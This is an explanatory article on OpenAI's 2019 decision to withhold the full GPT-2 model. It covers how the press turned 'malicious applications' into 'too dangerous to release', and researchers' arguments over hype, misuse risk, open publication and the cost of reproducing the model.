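# Press coverage and researcher criticism of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019

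## What did OpenAI withhold, and how did the press report it?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to assign probabilities to sequences of words, that can also write text. OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI declined to publish the full version because it feared that people would use the model to deceive and abuse others. Within a day, newspapers reported that GPT-2's creators thought it too dangerous to release.

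Many machine-learning researchers objected. Some thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and others thought withholding a model broke with the way their field shares its work. OpenAI published larger versions over the following months and released the full model in November 2019. People still bring up GPT-2 when an AI company calls one of its systems too risky to publish.

### The model

A language model treats a text as a series of symbols (words or pieces of words) and estimates how likely each one is, given everything before it. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, write the probability of a text $x$ made of symbols $s_1,\dots,s_n$ as a product:

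$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The program uses the same estimates to write. Given an opening, it computes a probability for every possible next symbol, picks one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process, without ever checking whether a sentence is true.

Training consists of adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT. Its training text came from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, provided the link had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. OpenAI took this as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. Radford and colleagues started from 45 million links and, after removing duplicates and cleaning up, had slightly over 8 million documents,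 or 40 gigabytes of text. (Hence a discrepancy in the coverage: most outlets gave the smaller number, while MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) has 45 million pages. TechRadar had "roughly 10 million news articles", which matches neither.)

GPT-2 interested researchers because it was trained only to predict the next word, yet it could answer questions about a passage and summarise articles. It could also translate a little French, apparently because the web pages it was trained on happened to contain scraps of French with English translations. It did most of these tasks worse than specialised systems, but it was very good at prediction itself. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage using a long stretch of context, the full model got 63% right. The previous record was 59%, and people score above 95%.

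The most widely shared sample began with two human-written sentences about a scientist who discovers a herd of unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes and finds that they speak perfect English. GPT-2 continued the story for nine paragraphs in the style of a science reporter. It named the species "Ovid's Unicorn" and invented and quoted an evolutionary biologist, Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. The tone and grammar hold up throughout, and Pérez remains in the story to the end, but the facts hold up less well. The unicorns are named for "their distinctive horn" but have four horns in the next sentence, and Pérez later recommends DNA tests to determine whether they descend from "a lost alien race".

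That text was the best of ten attempts. OpenAI printed the number of tries beside each sample: one for a news story about stolen nuclear material, two for a story about Miley Cyrus being caught shoplifting, and 25 for a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy. OpenAI also described the model's limits in the post, saying that it produced something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects, did poorly on technical ones, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

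### What OpenAI kept back, and why

OpenAI published the technical paper, the code for generating text and a smaller version of GPT-2. That version had 117 million parameters, about a thirteenth as many as the full model, and scored 46% on the LAMBADA benchmark, compared with 63% for the full model. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights (the trained parameter values, which let anyone with suitable hardware run the model), the training code and the dataset.

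OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was a departure for AI research, though it would have drawn no comment in many industries. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with people in the field. It describes a standing expectation that researchers promptly publish the software behind a paper, so that others can check the results and build on them. OpenAI had usually done so.

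It gave its reasons in the post. It could imagine people using such models to

- generate misleading news articles,
- impersonate others online,
- automate abusive or faked posts on social media,
- automate spam and phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords.

OpenAI presented these as misuses one could anticipate. It did not report finding anyone using GPT-2 this way, and it did not estimate how much the full model would help a propagandist who already had a staff of writers. It argued that the results, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, implied that fake content was getting cheaper to make.

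OpenAI hedged the decision, calling it "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and writing that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where people who find a flaw keep it private until someone can fix it and then publish. OpenAI conceded that some other researchers could reproduce the work, and claimed only that withholding would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field more time for discussion. It also promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, and did so in a follow-up post that August.

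OpenAI had predicted in its charter, nearly a year earlier, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It quoted this prediction when it withheld GPT-2 and suggested that the model might be an early case.

### The rollout

According to The Next Web, a technology news site, OpenAI emailed selected journalists about GPT-2 before the public announcement, under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time. The site called this "par for the course", and laboratories and scientific journals do routinely use embargoes. The embargo explains why a batch of stories appeared on 14 February, the day of the blog post, before most researchers had had a chance to read the paper.

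More unusually, OpenAI also gave journalists at several publications temporary access to the full model. Vincent (2019) disclosed this in *OpenAI’s New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, a story for The Verge, which was one of those publications. Vincent entered an antisemitic sentence and got back a paragraph in the same vein, which mentioned a book credited to Joseph Goebbels. MIT Technology Review gave the model a prompt about Donald Trump accidentally starting a war and received a passable wire story about Russian missile tracking. The Guardian gave it the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The BBC had less direct access. It wrote a prompt and OpenAI sent back the result, as Lee (2019) explained in *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI*. In one demonstration for the BBC, the model named the organiser of a protest march Paddy Power, which is the name of a chain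 of betting shops known to British readers. The BBC printed its sample as an image so that search engines could not pick up the text and show it as real BBC reporting.

Researchers outside OpenAI apparently had no comparable access. "No researchers that I know of got to see the large model", Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, wrote on Twitter five days later, "but journalists did." Gardner took this as proof of a deliberate publicity campaign. Outside researchers were best placed to judge how far GPT-2 went beyond existing systems, but they had to rely on the paper, the small version and samples that OpenAI had picked by hand.

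### From "malicious applications" to "too dangerous to release"

In its post, OpenAI attributed the decision to "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". That is the closest the post comes to the words "too dangerous to release", which do not appear in it.

The Guardian used the phrase "too dangerous to release" on the first day, in the headline of Hern (2019), *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release*. The headline qualified the claim with "may be" and attributed it to OpenAI by ending with "say creators". This is a defensible paraphrase, because OpenAI withheld the program for fear of misuse and admitted it was unsure about doing so, which in a sense means it thought the program might be too dangerous to release.

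Other headlines soon dropped the Guardian's "may be". By lunchtime the next day, the Independent had published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). Wired's "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public" also dropped the attribution to the creators, presenting the danger as fact. Metro and CNET left out the hedge too. Others kept an attribution but made the claim firmer. The Hustle's *OpenAI says its new robo-writer is too dangerous for public release* attributed the phrase to OpenAI, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* continued "That's Too Dangerous to Release". Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019) restored the "may be" but put the rest in quotation marks, which could lead readers to assume that somebody at OpenAI had used those words.

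The use of "malicious" changed in a similar way. OpenAI had applied the word to what people might do with the model. The BBC applied it to the AI itself, and The Week later did the same in the headline *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?*

Elon Musk's name helped draw attention to the story. Musk had co-founded OpenAI but, according to The Next Web, was no longer involved. OpenAI's blog post didn't mention him, but Gizmodo named him in its headline and the Independent named him in its first sentence. Gizmodo opened its second paragraph with his view that AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat". A reader introduced to GPT-2 this way would have had trouble guessing that the worry was spam and fake news. Guardian columnist Hannah Jane Parkinson told readers to "Brace for the robot apocalypse" in a piece about a program that could imitate her.

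The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, in an essay excerpted by Zeus News, complained that nearly every news site had run some version of the story within days by paraphrasing the outlets that broke it. The phrase "too dangerous to release" was still being attributed to OpenAI in April 2026, when the user surprisetalk (2026) on the technology forum Hacker News shared an old Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*.

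### The articles under the headlines

The Next Web wrote that "most of the actual reporting was quite deep, the headlines weren't". That seems right for the outlets with early access.

Wired's story had an alarming title but quoted Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, saying "We're not sounding the alarm". Vincent wrote in The Verge that GPT-2's writing "is usually easily identifiable as non-human", since it strays off topic and lacks overall coherence, and he thought its flexibility more impressive than its fluency. MIT Technology Review led with the fake war story and the prospect of automated disinformation. It warned that the program often produced "superficially coherent gibberish" and mentioned only after that, well down the page, that OpenAI would publish just a simplified version. Kahn's Bloomberg story, *This Article Is Fake News. But It’s Also The Work of AI* (2019), also opened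 with political disinformation. These reporters focused on what the program could do and treated the withholding as a detail.

The defence is weaker for other outlets' second-hand stories, where the body often repeats the headline. The Independent opened by reporting that the creators said the software "is too dangerous to make public", but all its quotations from OpenAI come from the blog post, which contains no such statement. In Forbes, Martin made the same attribution in *New AI Development So Advanced It's Too Dangerous To Release, Says Scientists*, and added that AI could now answer "like a human with little indication that it is a program", close to the opposite of what Vincent had found by using it. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had decided to "pump the brakes on the research", though OpenAI had withheld files and announced no pause in its work. Gizmodo also described GPT-2 as equal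 to specialised systems at translation and summarising, though OpenAI had written that it fell short of the best of them. The Week opened by describing the program as "deemed too dangerous for public consumption", but also reprinted Clark's remark to Wired about not sounding the alarm.

The trade paper Press Gazette ran a sober headline, *AI research firm holds back on release of text generator*, adding that the firm feared the tool could create fake news (Walker, 2019). CNN told readers in its headline that the program wrote so well that OpenAI wouldn't let them have it, which was flippant but accurate about the full model.

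Still, some of the alarm came from Clark himself. That week he told The Verge that language models were not as mature as deepfakes (convincing fake videos of real people) but were close enough to warrant caution, and that it might be "a better and safer world" if people discussed such dangers before they arrived. In the same interview he predicted that somebody would eventually use synthetic media "to break an information state", flooding the internet with "coherent nonsense" until real people could no longer hold real conversations. He told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had found it could generate "malicious-esque content quite easily", and that the technology would be usable for propaganda in "one or two years". These statements are consistent, since they treat GPT-2 as a warning about the harm a later model will do, but that distinction is hard to fit in a headline.

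OpenAI's own presentation added to the confusion. According to The Next Web, its representatives later explained that they had not meant that GPT-2 was known to be dangerous, only that they could not be sure it was safe, and that they were more concerned about text generators in general than about this one. The site blamed OpenAI's email to journalists, half of which was about a particular system and half about the ethics of publishing such systems at all. The same criticism applies to the blog post. Most of its policy discussion is about "large language models" as a class, but a sentence near the top cites concerns about misuse and says OpenAI is "not releasing the trained model", which gave journalists reason to connect the danger to GPT-2.

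The early coverage also carried dissent. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that people could easily make fake news without AI. Lee rang round for independent opinions and found that OpenAI was "not altogether popular" in its field. CNN set Christopher Manning of Stanford, who rolled his eyes at the decision, against Ryan Calo, a professor at the University of Washington, to whom it made sense. CNN did not mention that Calo had a connection to the announcement: OpenAI thanks him by name for comments on drafts of its post. (OpenAI added to that page in May 2019, so the comments may date from then.)

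## Did OpenAI exaggerate the danger to win attention?

Critics who accused OpenAI of hype could mean that GPT-2 was ordinary research, that it was less dangerous than OpenAI implied, or that OpenAI had withheld it to get press coverage. They often made all three claims together, but each could be true without the others. GPT-2 could be dangerous even if it was built by ordinary methods, and OpenAI could be right about the danger and still want the coverage.

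Within days of the announcement, Zachary Lipton made some version of each claim in an essay, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, which Zeus News reproduced. He asked whether OpenAI was right to withhold its code and data, and why any of this was news.

### An ordinary method with unusual results

Lipton saw GPT-2 as the next step in a series of recent advances. In 2018 the research group AllenNLP released ELMo, a pair of very large language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, which improved results on many other language tasks. Google followed with BERT, which learns by filling in blanks. That December another Google team applied the same sort of network to piano music, and Lipton, who has a background as a musician, was "taken aback by the long-term coherence of the pieces". In his view, GPT-2 used standard tools and a bigger dataset to produce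 more coherent output. He called the results "interesting but not surprising" and thought any of tens of equally strong labs might have produced them "in a month or two".

Hardly anyone disputed that account of the method, but people disagreed over whether its lack of novelty mattered. Lowe (2019), who had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017 and was defending it, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that there was "no algorithmic contribution here". According to Vincent (2019), in *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*, OpenAI agreed that GPT-2 was not a breakthrough as such.

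Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI company fast.ai, thought OpenAI mostly hadn't exaggerated the danger to win attention. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) argued that academics in the field publish for technical novelty, while everyone else cares about surprise and a technology's effect on society. GPT-2 had stunned every layperson he had talked to about it. He added that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that something can be done at all. Howard had helped develop the methods behind such models and had been warning about their misuse for some time, but he thought the wider community paid attention only when OpenAI showed them the results.

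One of Lipton's readers made a similar point. The reader, who directed a communication and health centre at Northwestern University and had published on machine learning in the 1980s, suggested that specialists had lost sight of how much these systems had improved in five years. Lipton agreed that the public should hear about the state of the art, but thought a "splashy press release" was a poor way to tell them.

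In late 2016, Lowe had searched the output of his own dialogue system for a single sentence that fitted the conversation, so he would have been moderately impressed if GPT-2 had only kept using Jorge Pérez's name to the end of the unicorn story. Some people suspected that GPT-2 was copying its training text. Lowe pointed to a check in the technical paper, which found that GPT-2's samples shared fewer word sequences with the training data than a held-out set of human writing did. That is good evidence against copying word for word, but weaker evidence against borrowing the outline of a story. Lowe also wanted to know how many openings OpenAI had tried before choosing the ones it published. OpenAI had disclosed only the number of attempts for each opening.

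Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, tried to settle the matter with benchmark scores in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of $n$ symbols it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\right)$$

GPT-2 scored a perplexity of 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Lower is better, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. The previous best was 99, and people score roughly 1 to 2. On (geometric) average, GPT-2 assigned the right word a probability of nearly 12%, compared with about 1% for the earlier system.

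On WikiText-103, a collection of high-quality Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 lowered the best previous perplexity only slightly, from 18.3 to 17.48. Critics noticed, and Shevlane quotes one researcher's tweet that GPT-2's perplexity there was "0.8 lower than previous sota [state of the art]. So it's dangerous now."

Both comparisons need qualification. The WikiText record belonged to Transformer-XL, a Google model trained on that collection. GPT-2 was not trained specifically on it, though Zelikman notes that 2% to 9% of the WikiText data overlapped with GPT-2's training text. Beating a specialized model without that training is impressive, but GPT-2 also had about ten times as many parameters. The LAMBADA comparison makes GPT-2's improvement look too large, since the score of 99 came from a 2016 paper and nobody had published a LAMBADA perplexity for Transformer-XL. Measured by correct last words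 instead, GPT-2 beat the record by only four percentage points.

So the benchmarks show a real improvement, but its size depends heavily on the test and the measure. The samples are more persuasive. Zelikman compared GPT-2's stories with one from a Facebook system of the previous year, which is shorter, more repetitive and inconsistent about whether its scientists have found a virus, a chemical or a monster. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought the "too dangerous to release" headline was overwrought but still called GPT-2's text "astoundingly humanlike". Lipton was right about the method, but making a known kind of model much larger had produced one that wrote noticeably better than its predecessors.

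### What would withholding it achieve?

Lipton found OpenAI's decision hard to understand because the method was ordinary. By withholding GPT-2, OpenAI seemed to presume that its technology differed from everyone else's. "Otherwise, what is achieved by withholding it?" he asked. He had taken the danger seriously since 2015, when he trained a neural network to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he thought the danger came from a technology that the whole field was developing, so one lab could do little about it by withholding one model.

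A commenter called Kaj replied that OpenAI had already answered this in its announcement, where it said the aim was to gain time for discussion. Lipton answered that "attempting to address" a question is different from "convincingly answering" it. He thought that the media blitz was unwarranted, that withholding this particular model achieved nothing, and that a "PR stunt" was the wrong way to open a serious discussion about misuse.

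Kaj had the stronger argument about what OpenAI had claimed. Lipton himself forecast that withholding the model would delay comparable ones by a month or two, and he didn't explain why even a short delay would be worthless. Howard, who also expected a delay of at least a couple of months, thought the "breathing room" worth having. Lipton might have had a stronger case against OpenAI's plan to revisit the decision after six months. If his forecast was right, other labs would by then have had comparable models for about four months.

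### How dangerous was it?

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, was among the most prominent critics. "We're still very far away from the risks", she said in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), adding that it was too early to withhold any research. She told Vincent that automated spam and misinformation were a real threat, but that limiting access to this model wouldn't solve it. Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had himself estimated that usable machine-written propaganda was one or two years away. The two seem to have disagreed more about how early a lab should start being careful than about GPT-2's abilities.

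Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, gave more specific reasons for doubt. He told Vincent that the quality of the writing rarely limits fake news, because much of it is copied and pasted from parts of other stories. Fluent prose wouldn't help spammers much either, since spam filters also check things like the sender's internet address and recent activity.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, objected with a joke. In a tweet he labelled as trolling, he wrote that every new human could potentially generate fake news and spread conspiracy theories, and asked whether we should stop making babies. The tweet implies that if the mere possibility of misuse justified withholding something, nobody could release anything. But the comparison leaves out speed and cost, since OpenAI was worried about text that could be produced quickly and cheaply.

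Lowe explained that worry more fully than OpenAI had. Governments already paid thousands of people to write slanted comments, he wrote, but a good enough text generator would let groups with less money do the same, and let governments do far more of it. Such campaigns work because people are swayed by how many others seem to hold a view, even a senseless one. This partly answers Rao, because copying and pasting works for a fake article but less well for a thousand comments that are supposed to come from different people. However, Lowe was describing a generator that could write at a human level, and he found it "hard to say" whether GPT-2 deserved this much caution.

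OpenAI had published nothing that would help anyone decide whether it had exaggerated the danger. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had offered a bullet-point list of general risks without "any semblance of a rigorous risk assessment". Rao thought OpenAI hadn't spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous. Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI who worked on the social effects of AI, told Vincent that OpenAI had consulted outside experts to gauge the risks, but its announcement did not include any findings from them.

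The dispute rested on a disagreement about who had the burden of proof. In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell said OpenAI was being cautious because it wasn't highly confident that people would use GPT-2 for good more than for harm. Rao held to the field's usual assumption that researchers should have evidence of danger before withholding anything. Dario Amodei, another OpenAI researcher, defended OpenAI's caution by pointing to social media. He told two researchers from Facebook that the designers of Twitter and Facebook hadn't considered that they might be changing how information works in a democracy, and "now we're paying the price".

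It's hard to call OpenAI's announcement exaggerated, because OpenAI said only that people might misuse such models and that it wasn't sure it was doing the right thing. A fairer complaint is that OpenAI offered no evidence about GPT-2 in particular, so readers had to guess how much of the worry applied to it. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* made the same complaint about the email to journalists.

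Brundage largely accepted this. He asked people to "distinguish what we said from what others said", but admitted that "we should have been more precise on that distinction" between GPT-2 and the broader class of systems. Journalists were responsible for most of the exaggeration in the headlines, though OpenAI had made it easy for them, and Clark's interviews are unlikely to have reduced the alarm.

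### The charge of a publicity stunt

Anandkumar first responded on Twitter by calling the decision "Malicious BS". In Lipton's paraphrase, she then accused OpenAI of making clickbait out of claims that the model was too dangerous to release. Clark replied there by repeating OpenAI's concerns about impersonation and fake news. That reply addressed the danger but didn't explain why reporters had seen the full model before researchers did.

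Clark told others on Twitter that part of the idea was "to have this conversation so we can figure out better approaches". He listed questions he thought were still open, such as how to assess a risk when finding out what a system can do requires testing it, and who should do the testing.

According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created the widely used neural-network library Keras, was among those who called the affair irresponsible, fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Matt Gardner made the same charge at the end of his complaint about the journalists' early access, saying that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". The early access and the embargo show that OpenAI wanted coverage, but not that it withheld the model to get it, since labs also seek coverage for models they release.

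Lipton's second question was why this was news at all, and his answer depends less on OpenAI's intentions. He wrote that news should depend on supply, since nobody can report what hasn't happened. But some subjects, such as AI, Bitcoin and the Kardashians, have an audience that looks for new articles every day whether or not anything has happened. Overworked journalists have to find something to give that audience, and the blogs of famous labs provide a "just-reliable-enough source of stories". As a result, whoever runs the blog can push almost any narrative.

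One of Lipton's readers doubted his point about demand, arguing that few people look for news about the Kardashians or Bitcoin and most simply click on what they are shown, but labs with famous blogs benefit either way. Lipton's account also slightly weakens the case that withholding GPT-2 was a stunt. If a famous lab can get routine work into the news by blogging about it, OpenAI didn't need to withhold anything to get coverage, though doing so did get it a better headline.

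Despite what he said to Kaj, Lipton didn't insist that the decision was a stunt. He thought both sides might be partly right. OpenAI's staff often talked about AI getting into the wrong hands, and GPT-2's fake articles might really have worried them. But he also thought OpenAI had a history of using its blog to publicize immature work and of playing up the safety angle. His example was a New York Times story about OpenAI's finding that a program given the wrong goal will learn to do the wrong thing, which he considered unsurprising.

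Lowe pointed out that OpenAI had invited journalists to write about its research and that, as a nonprofit, it could expect publicity to bring in donations. He asked how we know that it wasn't mainly after influence and money, and answered, "The short answer is: we don't." He found it easy to believe in OpenAI's good intentions because he knew many of the people involved, which is an honest reason but doesn't help anyone who doesn't know them.

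The best evidence on motive comes from Shevlane's later interviews with OpenAI staff. A senior member, whom he calls Cameron, remembered colleagues trying out GPT-2 during 2018 and asking whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Some people told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and the quality startled him.

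But Cameron also said that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing". OpenAI wanted to start changing the field's habits "when it will seem like a big joke", so that the new habits would be in place when it mattered. In January 2019, a Google blog post on Transformer-XL listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that others were about to talk about the subject and that "we should try and frame this".

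Cameron had a stake in the story and gave this account after the event. Still, someone inventing a flattering account would probably have left out the part about getting in before Google. If Cameron is right, OpenAI was worried about misuse and also wanted attention, because a symbolic gesture is pointless without an audience. The public record doesn't settle whether it wanted that attention for the issue or for itself, since the embargoed email to reporters would have served either purpose.

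OpenAI would have had trouble avoiding the accusation in any case. As Shevlane points out, a lab that calls its model dangerous is also claiming to have built something new and powerful. University researchers already felt that company labs got too much of the credit for shared progress, so they took the warning as a boast. OpenAI was also raising capital that year and moving away from being purely nonprofit, which made selfish motives easier to suspect. And many researchers feared that inflated public expectations of AI would lead to disappointment and funding cuts, as they had before.

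There is some evidence that OpenAI did not set out to exaggerate the danger. Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI had warned journalists that the model sometimes breaks, and had hoped they would notice this and report it. He said they did, "but perhaps not to the same extent we imagined". Lowe thought that even if OpenAI was driven by greed or hype, the issues it had raised deserved to be taken seriously. That seems right, because a lab's reasons for issuing a warning don't affect whether the warning is true.

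The sarcasm bothered Lowe most. Researchers had a running joke about announcing an amazing breakthrough that was too dangerous to share. Lowe worried that newcomers who saw famous scientists making fun of "those nerds who are not releasing their silly ML model" would pick up the contempt without thinking about the question, as he believed he would have done as a master's student. One researcher argued on Twitter that DeepMind had behaved more responsibly with WaveNet, a program that produces very realistic speech, because it published it without making a fuss. Lowe replied that DeepMind's initial release hadn't mentioned ethics at all.

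The mockery may also make opinion look more one-sided than it was. The forum post *The hacker learns to trust* said that news and Twitter, which both favour anger, had mainly selected for the stunt theory. Kristian Hammond, a professor at Northwestern, told Axios that the decision was "amazingly responsible". Howard told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing, "even if they communicated it sub-optimally".

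Lowe wanted researchers to discuss all this in "a venue that is not Twitter". In late February, the machine-learning podcast TWIML provided one by hosting a 67-minute live panel with Brundage, Askell, Anandkumar and other researchers, published as *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). The Next Web recommended it but doubted that the general public would sit through an hour of "polite, rational people calmly discussing ethics in AI".

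## Did withholding the model hurt research without preventing misuse?

A critic could accept OpenAI's stated motives and still think withholding GPT-2 was a mistake. OpenAI admitted that some other groups could reproduce the model. If those groups included the people most likely to abuse it, withholding it mainly hindered everyone else.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, argued in the magazine that OpenAI should release the model. His article, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, is often cited with "Dear" at the start of its title. Zelikman wrote his defence of OpenAI in reply.

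### The Photoshop argument

Zhang divides dangerous technologies into destructive ones, like atom bombs and engineered viruses, which do physical damage, and deceptive ones, like deepfakes and Photoshop, which work by changing what people believe. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to control both the uranium and the instructions. Even for destructive technologies, Zhang thinks declining to publish is not enough by itself, because somebody else will make the same discovery within years or even months. But a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it, so the best protection is to publicise it as widely as possible.

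His main example is photo editing. Stalin had executed enemies removed from photographs, and Zhang thinks this worked because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave anyone with a computer much better tools, but Zhang argues that society came through "relatively unscathed" because everyone knows about Photoshop. He expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way.

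That history is incomplete, since Stalin also controlled the press and the police, and a Soviet citizen who noticed a missing face could do little about it. But OpenAI agreed with the general point, and wrote in its announcement that the public would have to become more sceptical of text online, just as deepfakes called for more scepticism about images.

A bigger problem is that Zhang's argument supports telling people about GPT-2, which OpenAI had done. It doesn't show that anyone needed the weights. Zhang gave three reasons why disclosure alone was insufficient:

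- **Speed.** Researchers can build on a published model immediately instead of reconstructing it. Zhang also feared that other labs would stop sharing if OpenAI did.
- **Public awareness.** People outside the field rarely read research blogs, but they do see what others make with open code. Zhang's examples were a popular website of computer-generated faces and an AI-generated portrait that sold for nearly half a million dollars.
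- **Verification.** Zhang didn't doubt OpenAI's results, but he pointed out that OpenAI had earned that trust by publishing its earlier work. Less honest labs would benefit if the field stopped expecting proof.

The point about public awareness is the weakest of these in GPT-2's case, since newspapers had covered the model within a day, largely because OpenAI was withholding it. The point about speed is stronger, and OpenAI partly conceded it, writing in its post that nobody could control research in this area "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole".

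### Zhang's correction

Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous. Like Lowe, he was bothered that OpenAI had hand-picked the openings as well as the best attempts. If a story begins with unicorns that speak English, a sentence that would normally look like nonsense can seem to fit. Besides the confusion over the number of horns, he noticed that the story says the scientists have solved a mystery after "almost two centuries", even though they have only just found the unicorns.

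Zhang compared GPT-2 to much simpler programs that use fixed grammatical rules to produce postmodernist essays or mathematics papers. Their output can look right to an outsider but means nothing. He thought GPT-2 was better than any other text generator he had seen, but he didn't think anyone could directly misuse any of the samples OpenAI had shown.

Zhang had to correct his essay after Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's first author, pointed out that it linked to the wrong page of raw output. The corrected version says the unselected samples are "much closer to the cherry-picked stories".

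The correction weakens Zhang's premise that GPT-2 was too incoherent to misuse, because typical output was closer to OpenAI's showcase than he had thought. OpenAI had said in a footnote that its chosen samples were "not too unrepresentative", and Lowe had already directed readers to the hundreds of raw samples OpenAI published. But the unicorn story still contradicts itself, and the correction doesn't affect the Photoshop argument, which would apply even to a perfect text generator.

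### Why text might be different

Zelikman's reply in The Gradient was mainly about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, which doesn't require much coherence. In the American dispute over net neutrality (rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic alike), people could recognise fake comments because they followed almost the same template. GPT-2 could write any number of different short comments in response to any headline, and a two-sentence comment has little room to contradict itself. Zelikman added that fake news articles had never needed to be consistent either, as long as they roughly repeated the headline.

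Lowe thought such comments might be harder to detect than fake videos. A video contains so much detail that software can search it for flaws, but a short comment gives a detector only a few words to examine. Fake text does have to appear in large quantities to matter, whereas one good fake video can do damage by itself. Howard had told The Verge that machine-written prose could "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". "Impossible" may be too strong, since Zelikman noted that Google's reCAPTCHA, a test for telling people from bots, had started relying more on users' identity and activity, which don't depend on how well a comment is written.

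Zelikman also thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people use pictures and text differently. Online, pictures mostly support what someone has said or written, while nearly everything people tell each other about the world is in words. People who stopped trusting text would therefore have much less to rely on than people who stopped trusting photographs, who could still read about events.

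Knowing that some comments are fake doesn't tell a reader which ones, either. Zelikman went through the ways websites and readers might adapt:

- Sites could verify every user, but only about 0.1% of Twitter's users were verified, and people could sell verified accounts.
- Readers could listen only to people they trusted, but this would create echo chambers and wouldn't work on an open forum.
- Sites could require longer posts, in a kind of "reverse-Twitter", but few people want to write an essay every time they comment, and better models would eventually manage the length.

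This is a good answer to Zhang, whose argument assumes that people can act on what they know. But Zelikman expected someone to put a version of the model online within a few months, and he thought the governments and large corporations with most to gain from astroturfing could easily pay for their own. His essay makes a much better case that text generators are dangerous than that withholding this one would prevent the harm, though he hoped the delay would give lawmakers some time to respond.

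### Who could afford to rebuild GPT-2?

Howard estimated the cost of rebuilding GPT-2 the day after the announcement. He couldn't find OpenAI's own figure, so he started from its previous model, GPT, which had taken eight GPUs (the graphics chips that researchers use to train such models) a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. Howard guessed that OpenAI had become more efficient but that the new model needed more passes through its training data, and he assumed that these two effects cancelled out. That left ten times the work, or 80 GPUs for a month. Amazon rented out its spare servers, with eight GPUs each, for 7.34 dollars an hour, so ten of them for 30 days would cost

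$$10\times 7.34\times 24\times 30\approx 53{,}000\ \text{dollars}$$

Howard rounded this to 50,000 dollars and thought trial and error might double it. A group in less of a hurry could buy an eight-GPU machine for about 20,000 dollars and train the model in ten months, with some extra time and money for data and mistakes.

The assumption that the two effects cancelled out was largely a guess, but the result was close to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's figure. In a quote on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), Karpathy put the cost of OpenAI's own training run at about $43,000.

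Withholding the weights kept out people who couldn't raise about $100,000, whatever they wanted the model for. It would delay everyone else by perhaps a couple of months. Howard thought the most likely serious abuse was a foreign power expanding its existing disinformation campaigns, and a foreign power could easily afford that sum.

Robert Munro, who now writes as Monarch and had worked on machine learning for disaster response, reached a similar conclusion that week. In *Should I Open-Source My Model?* (Monarch, 2019), he applied a rule from computer security: assume that someone can break any defence, and try to make breaking it more trouble than it is worth. He suggested that OpenAI could have said openly that withholding GPT-2 would stop most lone trolls from recreating it, but not a large group of scientists, possibly working for a state.

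OpenAI could have made the modest, defensible claim that withholding GPT-2 would keep it from trolls and small-time spammers, which has some value even if only for a few months. But OpenAI had also warned about disinformation campaigns and malicious political actors, and withholding the model did much less against those.

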